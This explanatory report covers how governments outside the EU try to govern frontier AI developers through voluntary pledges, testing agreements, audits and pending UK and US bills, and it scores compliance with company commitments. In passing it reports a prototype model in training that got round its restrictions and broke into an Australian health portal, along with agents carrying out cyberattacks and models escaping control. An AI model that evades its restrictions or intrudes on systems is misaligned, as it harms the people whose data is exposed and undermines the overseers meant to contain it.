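# Governing frontier AI without binding legislation outside the European Union

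## What governing frontier AI without a statute means

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and working arrangements through which governments try to influence the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Union relies mainly on a statute, the EU AI Act. As of early December 2026, most other governments have no comparable law in force. In the United States, federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though that may change once the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Britain also has no legislative framework for frontier AI, a central concern of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). On 10 November, Australian ministers promised a law but gave no draft bill,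 start date or threshold for deciding which companies it would cover, as the law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Governments without a frontier AI statute can still influence developers. They collect voluntary commitments, test models by agreement, encourage outside audits and apply existing laws to AI. Developers can ignore some of these measures much more easily than others.

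### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An example from 2026 is Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is particularly strong in cybersecurity. Because the frontier moves, anyone writing a rule about it has to define where it begins, usually by training compute or by capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can estimate that number before training starts, so it knows early which duties apply. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and better methods can produce a more dangerous model with the same compute. Measuring capability directly comes closer to what matters, but somebody has to design and run the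 tests, and the results arrive only once the model exists. The Australian government has so far chosen neither approach, and describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability".

Binding legislation is a statute that places duties on developers, with a penalty or a power to stop them if they fail. The EU AI Act is the main example. US states can pass such laws too. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and a panel of experts wants to cut that to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

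A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government. No court or regulator can enforce the promise itself, but a company that breaks it may still face a claim under another law, such as one against misleading consumers. Most frontier companies have agreed to a set of safety principles named after Seoul, where governments and companies met in 2024. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that those principles could supply most of the content of a British law.

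Soft law is guidance that a public body issues but nobody is legally required to follow. Unlike a voluntary commitment, it involves no promise from a company. The law firm TLT (2026) describes one example in its October briefing, the British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, which sorts the risks of AI projects into nine categories, including fairness, accountability and technical security. The government wrote the toolkit for public bodies that buy or use AI, and it does not oblige frontier developers to change anything.

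### Who makes frontier models, and whose law reaches them

Companies from the United States and China make nearly all frontier models, mostly because of the cost. Training one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres with the electricity to run them, scarce research staff, and investors or a parent company willing to spend billions before any revenue comes in. Few firms elsewhere can assemble all of that. Other countries also depend on these two for supplies. An Australian parliamentary committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can limit access to models and hardware even among close allies, as Piper Alderman reported in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could narrow the gap with what he calls the "Sino-American duopoly",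 but only by building on models that others have released and massively expanding its data centres. Britain is already a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

This concentration limits what a statute can do. A state can enforce its law against people, property and business on its own territory. A country that hosts no frontier developer can therefore set conditions for the sale and use of models at home, such as by requiring tests before a model goes on sale, fining a local subsidiary, or forbidding hospitals to use a product. But it cannot send inspectors into a training run in California or order the run to stop. The Commons committee said that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

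A government can partly get around this problem by making access to its market conditional on how a model is trained, and Australia plans something similar. Its duties would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in the country, and would include security controls at every stage of development as well as deployment. A company that refused to comply would eventually lose access to the Australian market. The strength of that threat depends on the size of the market and on what else the company has in the country. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney.

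Even a well-drafted condition of entry leaves two gaps. The first is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese developers are releasing more and more of them, and once copies have spread, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them. The developer may also have no office, customers or bank account in the country where people use its model. The second gap is harm that a model causes before anyone sells it. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got round its restrictions and broke into a part of an Australian health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI raised the alarm only in September, with a message to a generic inbox that officials check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A rule requiring tests before sale would not have helped in this case. A duty to report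 incidents might have, because OpenAI does business in Australia and would have had something to lose by not reporting.

For these reasons, most proposals from countries without a large developer include international measures. The Australian committee suggested that companies training offshore could meet its evaluation requirements through the network of government AI safety institutes. It wants early access for Australian agencies only where the training takes place in Australia. Two years earlier, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) had argued that a domestic bill needs international scope because models and their effects cross borders easily. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, now hopes to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its aims, listed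 in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. Such a compact could have an effect abroad that a British statute could not, but only if the United States and China joined it and kept to it.

### From codes to statutes

One can rank the available tools by what happens when a developer declines to cooperate. Very little happens under a non-binding code, since the developer has agreed to nothing. A company's public promise is stronger because breaking it does some damage to the company's reputation with customers, staff and officials.

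Voluntary testing agreements let a government gather its own evidence about AI models. Under such agreements, the UK AI Security Institute receives early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, so it relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

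An outside audit can go further than a test of the finished model, because an auditor may also examine the company's records, procedures and staff. But audits are weaker when developers hire their own auditors, because the auditors want to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. As one remedy, the experts who advised California's governor suggested having state officials assign evaluations to auditors.

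Governments can also apply pressure through existing laws on data protection, competition, consumer safety or computer crime. British policy relies heavily on these powers. Ministers prefer to have regulators who know their own sectors oversee how AI is used, and to leave the underlying models alone. The pressure ranges from monitoring to lawsuits. After the summer's hacking incidents, Britain's data regulator said it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents, and Florida is asking a court to restrict OpenAI's future model development in a child safety case. Courts can impose real penalties, but general laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and the officials who enforce them may not understand the technology. The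 Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sees merit in regulating by use but finds many British regulators short of resources, powers and technical expertise.

A statute written for frontier AI is one of the strongest forms of governance, at least on paper. The regulator that the Commons committee proposes could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already running, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

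The ranking is rough because many arrangements fall between voluntary and binding. A voluntary scheme may be backed by the threat of regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has said that the government would look at regulation if the present arrangements stopped protecting the public, so a company that withdraws from testing in London risks prompting the law it wants to avoid. This works only while companies believe the threat. A legislature can also pass a statute without penalties. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, as passed, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no fine if they don't. Lawmakers may instead soften a binding duty. The Australian committee wants to require companies to report unauthorised activity by their systems but stop regulators from using those reports to penalise them, since a company that expects a fine for what it reports has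 a reason to report less. Regulators could still investigate on their own and impose penalties for what they found.

The same text can also move along the scale from voluntary to binding. According to press accounts that the Tony Blair Institute cites, an earlier plan for a British bill would have made the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding. The commitments would have stayed the same, but breaking them would have had legal consequences.

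### Five tests for any tool

Because a tool's label reveals so little, it helps to ask the same questions about each one. In an invented example, Halden is a US company that builds frontier models, and Norland is a mid-sized country with a small testing institute but no frontier developer. Halden publicly promises Norland's government that the institute may test every new model for ten working days before release.

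| Test | Question | Halden's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whom and what does the tool cover? | Halden's released models. Rivals that promised nothing fall outside, and so do models that Halden uses only in-house. |
| Information | What does the government learn? | How a finished model behaves in ten days of tests. It learns nothing about training or past incidents. |
| Verification | Who checks the information? | The institute runs its own tests, but takes Halden's word that customers will get the same version. |
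| Power to act | What can anyone do about a bad result? | The institute can warn Halden and Norland's ministers. Halden can release the model anyway. |
| Durability | Will the tool survive a change of leadership, market or politics? | Halden can withdraw whenever it likes, and a new government in Norland can close the institute. |

Suppose that the institute finds that a new model will help an amateur break into hospital networks, and Halden delays the release for a month to fix the fault. The outcome is good, but the promise still does badly on power to act, because the delay was Halden's choice, and Halden might have chosen differently if a competitor had been about to launch. Evidence that a voluntary tool worked once is therefore weaker than it looks, unless we also know what the company gave up by cooperating.

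Suppose Norland replaces the promise with a statute requiring any company that sells a frontier model there to give the institute the same ten days. Unlike the promise, the statute covers every seller, lets the government block a sale if the results are bad, and stays in force if Halden changes its mind. The institute can't learn or verify any more than before, because it has the same ten days and the same doubt about versions. Halden could also respond by launching everywhere except Norland. Neither the promise nor the statute would apply if an agent in one of Halden's training runs in the United States broke into a Norland ministry's computers.

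The Commons committee's list of ten gaps in British safeguards includes many of the same points, among them no statutory access to models, no independent verification and no power to halt a release. Durability is less obvious in a list of missing powers, but it is a current concern in Britain, where Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models as under threat.

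### Whether to legislate now

The main argument for legislating now is that companies should not be the ones to decide whether their own models are safe. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they set different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A company racing its competitors has reason to judge its own models leniently, and other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong. Voluntary cooperation gives a government no guaranteed access and no way to act when it disagrees with a company's assessment. Some developers accept this argument. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a law that would let government block unsafe models, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Statutes also take years to draft and staff, so a government that waits for a disaster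 will legislate too late.

The case against a statute starts with how little lawmakers know about a technology that is changing so fast. A threshold fixed in 2026 may miss the dangerous models of 2028 and burden harmless ones, and legislatures are slow to correct mistakes. Large companies can also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their challengers. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned of "moat digging" by AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A statute may serve a country without a developer even worse, because a legal duty could lead companies to withdraw the early access they now give freely and would not change how models are trained abroad.

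## Frontier AI bills in Britain and the United States that have not become law

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not published a bill. In the United States, members of Congress have published several, but none has become law. A British government with a Commons majority largely controls what Parliament debates, so ministers could have introduced a short bill at almost any time. American sponsors, by contrast, need votes from both parties in the Senate and the signature of a president who has mocked the idea.

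### From a short British bill to none

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out plans for the new parliamentary session, the British government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models but named no bill. Ministers later drafted a narrow bill that would have required companies to give their models to UK AISI for testing.

UK AISI was already testing models by agreement, so the draft would mainly have broadened that testing and made it more durable. To act on a bad result, ministers would also have needed the power to delay or prohibit a release, which a duty to hand over a model does not give them.

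British ministers had planned to publish a frontier AI bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the press reported that they had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dropped the short draft in favour of a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, planned for the next parliamentary session. The King's Speech that opened that session on 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill.

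### Four explanations for the delay

A wish to align with Washington would fit the timing of the first delay. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and within weeks Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. It fits the situation at the end of 2026 less well, because Burnham now publicly disagrees with Trump about the need for guardrails, and members of Congress from both parties have sponsored bills that go further than the abandoned British draft. But Burnham also wants the United States to sign his Manchester Compact, which gives him a reason to avoid a quarrel over a domestic law.

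Copyright is a weaker explanation for the delay. British ministers and the creative industries have fought since late 2024 over whether developers may train models on protected work without permission. The short draft was unrelated to that dispute, which could hold up the safety measures only because ministers decided to put them in the same bill as copyright.

Economic growth has clearly mattered to the government. Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in July 2026 to improve public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. But a duty that applied only to developers of the most powerful models would have directly affected almost no British start-ups. The main risk to growth was that an American company might have launched its models late in Britain or invested elsewhere. California's reporting law has not driven the big developers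 out of the state, but their staff already live there, and they have less reason to stay in Britain.

The speed of the technology is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but not a good reason to avoid a duty to provide access, because a tester who receives each new model learns about the changes as they come. The comprehensive bill was much more at risk of becoming outdated than the short one it replaced.

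Broadening the bill also meant deciding what an AI bill is for. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wants a law covering AI across all sectors, which he argues would benefit citizens, investors and innovators. Another speaker, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, praised UK AISI as world leading and supported a short statute that would oblige existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. Neither proposal is mainly about frontier developers. A minister who tries to satisfy these peers, the creative industries and people worried about loss of control has to negotiate several different laws.

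### Parliament's attempts and the Prime Minister's compact

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in September 2026, and the Commons business committee has proposed a regulator with the power to stop an AI release. Ministers do not have to accept either recommendation.

Individual MPs can introduce their own bills. Alex Sobel has one on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was scheduled for Friday 13 November. These bills compete for time on a few Fridays a year. Once debating time runs out in the afternoon, a single MP can block one by objecting, so they seldom become law without the government's support.

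Amendments proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would avoid the shortage of parliamentary time, because ministers want that government bill passed. But an amendment has to stay within the bill's subject, the security of networks and essential services, so a clause on AI systems that threaten infrastructure would fit more easily than a full licensing scheme for developers. A government with a majority can also vote an amendment down.

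Burnham's language about AI has become much more urgent. Before he gave evidence to MPs on 30 November, he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). At the hearing he said that AI was at a "tipping point" and that the prospect of AI systems building better ones without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Part of the reason came from UK AISI, which, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

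IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* sets out four safeguards that Burnham proposed. People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents. Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should share in the benefits. Britain could put the second and third into domestic law without waiting for other countries, but Burnham wants countries to agree the safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. In the meantime, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and UK AISI is to publish proposed international technical standards.

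If Britain waits for that summit, more than three years will have passed since the King's Speech that promised legislation. An agreement in Manchester would still need domestic law, in Britain and elsewhere, before anyone could enforce it against a company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed American proposal before Congress, began as the safety provisions of a much larger draft. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released that draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, for discussion. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so they split it up. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER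 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The act would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Every covered developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counting affiliates and looking back three years. It would also have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department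 of Commerce. The verifier would assess the company continuously and could see its unredacted records at any time.

Suppose Halden, the invented company from the earlier example, has spent $15 billion of its investors' money on AI but earned only $1 billion. It would count as large but not very large, because the top tier requires both high spending and high revenue. It would therefore avoid the most intensive checks, even if its models were as dangerous as any other company's. Officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

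The verifier's standard is also weak. It must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects large benefits could use them to justify a good deal of danger. The verifier would have an auditor's conflict of interest, because it would be judging those expectations while working for the company that holds them. Licensing would give the government some leverage over verifiers, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on their independence, but the developer would still choose and pay them.

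The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require government approval before a release. A catastrophe means a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would have to result from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only with a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

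These powers would cover training and internal use as well as public release, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing. The secretary could act on a foreseeable risk of disaster, but it would be hard to prove a risk of that size within days, about a model that only its developer fully understands. The act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, so the government would give up the other powers it now improvises with.

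Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day each. The penalty for ignoring an emergency order would be up to $10 million a day, and wilfully ignoring one would be a crime. The summary contains no general start date. The bill would give the Department of Commerce 180 days to write the central rules, including the minimum contents of a safety framework.

Industry and safety groups have criticized different parts of the plan. NetChoice, a trade group, warned that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose trade secrets, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. The larger dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse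 than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws only on frontier developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the act, considers this narrower preemption a real answer to the critics. The act would still displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, the only American statutes of their kind.

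Trahan now seems to agree with some of the objections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she is rewriting the act to override only state laws weaker than it, and to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### The rival bills

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stricter rules. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the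 sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so details that determine how strong the law would be could still change.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deployment. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the trigger for the pause at 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold at which the EU AI Act adds duties.

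Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could force a company to dissolve. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's weak point is its definition, because "human cognitive performance" has no agreed measure and a prosecutor would have to prove to a jury that a system had reached it, or easily could. The compute threshold is much easier to enforce, but it would cover many models that nobody regards as superintelligent. The ban would bind only those under US jurisdiction, so the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

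| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | SAFE AI Act, in outline | Sanders-Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Frontier developers | For the pause, systems above a reported 10²⁵ operations; for the ban, any superintelligence |
| Who tests | The developer, a yearly auditor for large firms and a licensed verifier for the largest | The developer, with outside checks | The developer, with review by a new federal department |
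| Can the government block a release? | Only by a temporary emergency order | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, since deployment needs approval |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an order, and prosecution if wilful | Civil penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies |
| Timing | Central rules within 180 days | Bill text still to come | Pause lasts until the new rules and review process exist |

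Other members of Congress have proposed bills that address a single problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would help in an emergency only if someone recognized the emergency and decided to shut the system down.

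Anthropic has also given members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) compares with the company's June framework. Under that framework, the rules would apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Meeting either threshold is enough, so low revenue alone would not exempt Halden. The company's draft gives the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act does. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Amodei's outline of 30 November has a different emphasis. Common Dreams reported that it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

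### Sixty votes and a veto

All these bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before the 120th Congress takes over in January 2027. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a House vote in December. Unless both chambers pass the act very quickly, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it with a new number and under new committee chairs.

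Those chairs will be Democrats, whose party won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but senators can block most bills by prolonging debate unless 60 of them vote to end it. Even a united Democratic Party would therefore need four Republican votes in the Senate.

The president can then veto what Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. Senate Democrats could in theory abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but they would gain little while the president was ready to veto the bills they passed.

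Trump's record suggests that he would oppose binding legislation on frontier AI. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he has encouraged the companies to police themselves. However, the voluntary accord he signed with them that month left open the possibility of future regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Public opinion may also change his position or his party's. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills, since the local ballot measures that passed the same day were about data centres.

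Preemption is the most obvious thing to bargain with. Many companies would accept federal duties in return for one national set of rules, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. But safety groups are unlikely to accept that trade. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Maloy's wish to leave room for Utah suggests that the question does not divide neatly along party lines either. Trahan's rewrite will win over some Democrats, but if she loses Obernolte's support because of it, she will need other Republicans who can bring colleagues with them.

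Sponsors could also attach a few provisions to a bill that has to pass, as members of both parties are trying to do by adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill. An incident-reporting duty might pass this way, since it is short and the large developers and safety advocates both favour more disclosure, but a new federal department would not.

### Whether waiting is the cautious choice

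Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. There is a serious argument for waiting. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on stronger models, and UK AISI itself is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Legislating too soon may also do lasting damage. As Bullock's criticism of the June draft shows, a weak federal law that overrides state laws could leave Americans with less protection than they had. On this view, legislators should let testers and states learn more first.

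The argument against waiting is that governments learn much less in the meantime than they could. According to the ARI letter, companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. Requiring companies to report incidents or hand over models would give cautious legislators the information they want. Uncertainty is therefore a strong argument against detailed technical standards but a very weak one against access and reporting requirements.

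Recent cyberattacks offer only limited evidence for pre-release testing. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that attackers had used AI tools against the work and pensions ministry. Investigators have not established who was responsible for the attack on the ministry. Until they know which tools the attackers used, they cannot say whether pre-release testing would have made any difference.

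British experience suggests that trying to do everything at once caused the more damaging delay. The short bill of 2024 would have given UK AISI a legal right to test models, and ministers could have dealt with copyright and other issues later. Legislators who fear that a rule will go out of date can also give it an end date. Under the American draft of June 2026, the preemption of state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. Parliament or Congress could put the same time limit on a compute threshold.

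## Promises companies have made to governments, and how many they kept

Since 2023, frontier developers have made four main sets of safety pledges to governments, and all are still voluntary. The short bill that British ministers dropped in 2025 would have made one of these promises, to let UK AISI test their models, a legal duty.

| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | None, though the companies promised to start at once | Nobody |
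| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 9 | None | Governments help to test models, but nobody checks that companies hand them over |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Nobody |
| The Accord, September 2026 | 6 | None at signing; later, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for some steps | Each company's own staff, outside auditor and board |

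### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies to make promises to President Biden's White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They would have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to look for dangers (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They would publish reports on their models' abilities, limitations and safety test results. They would also research the risks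 of AI to society and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4, but that now includes every frontier model. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place. O'Brien and Miller pointed out in their report on the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

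The best evidence on compliance comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

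The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got more than two of the three points. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored above two-thirds.)

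A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights closely but not say how, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had met each of the security indicators. The others could therefore probably disclose more without much danger.

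Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no such models and had nothing to label. All 16 got credit for joining a forum where companies share information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

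The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and vague wording was one of the main reasons. One commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams. If careful researchers cannot agree on what that requires, it is very hard to show that a company has failed to do it.

The study also can't show how much the pledges changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had good commercial reasons to do anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. They mention that Melissa Heikkilä had earlier asked the first seven companies what they had done, for *MIT Technology Review*. The six that replied had more to show on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information, which roughly matches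 the scores.

### What companies agreed at Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI took part in a session on safety testing with ten national governments and the European Union.

According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their own models and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after deployment. No company promised to give a particular institute a particular model by a particular date. Journalists have often described the outcome as a much stronger commitment to hand over models. Jackson (2025), for example, wrote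 in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that nine companies had agreed to submit frontier models for government evaluation before deployment.

According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given UK AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to. The public statement set no deadline, so nobody could say from its text alone that the companies had broken a promise. If they had made a firmer promise in private, they were failing to keep it. UK AISI now receives early access from several developers, so the understanding seems to have had some effect, but more slowly than ministers had led people to expect.

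### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included companies from much more of the world. The original 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu is from China. Four more companies joined later.

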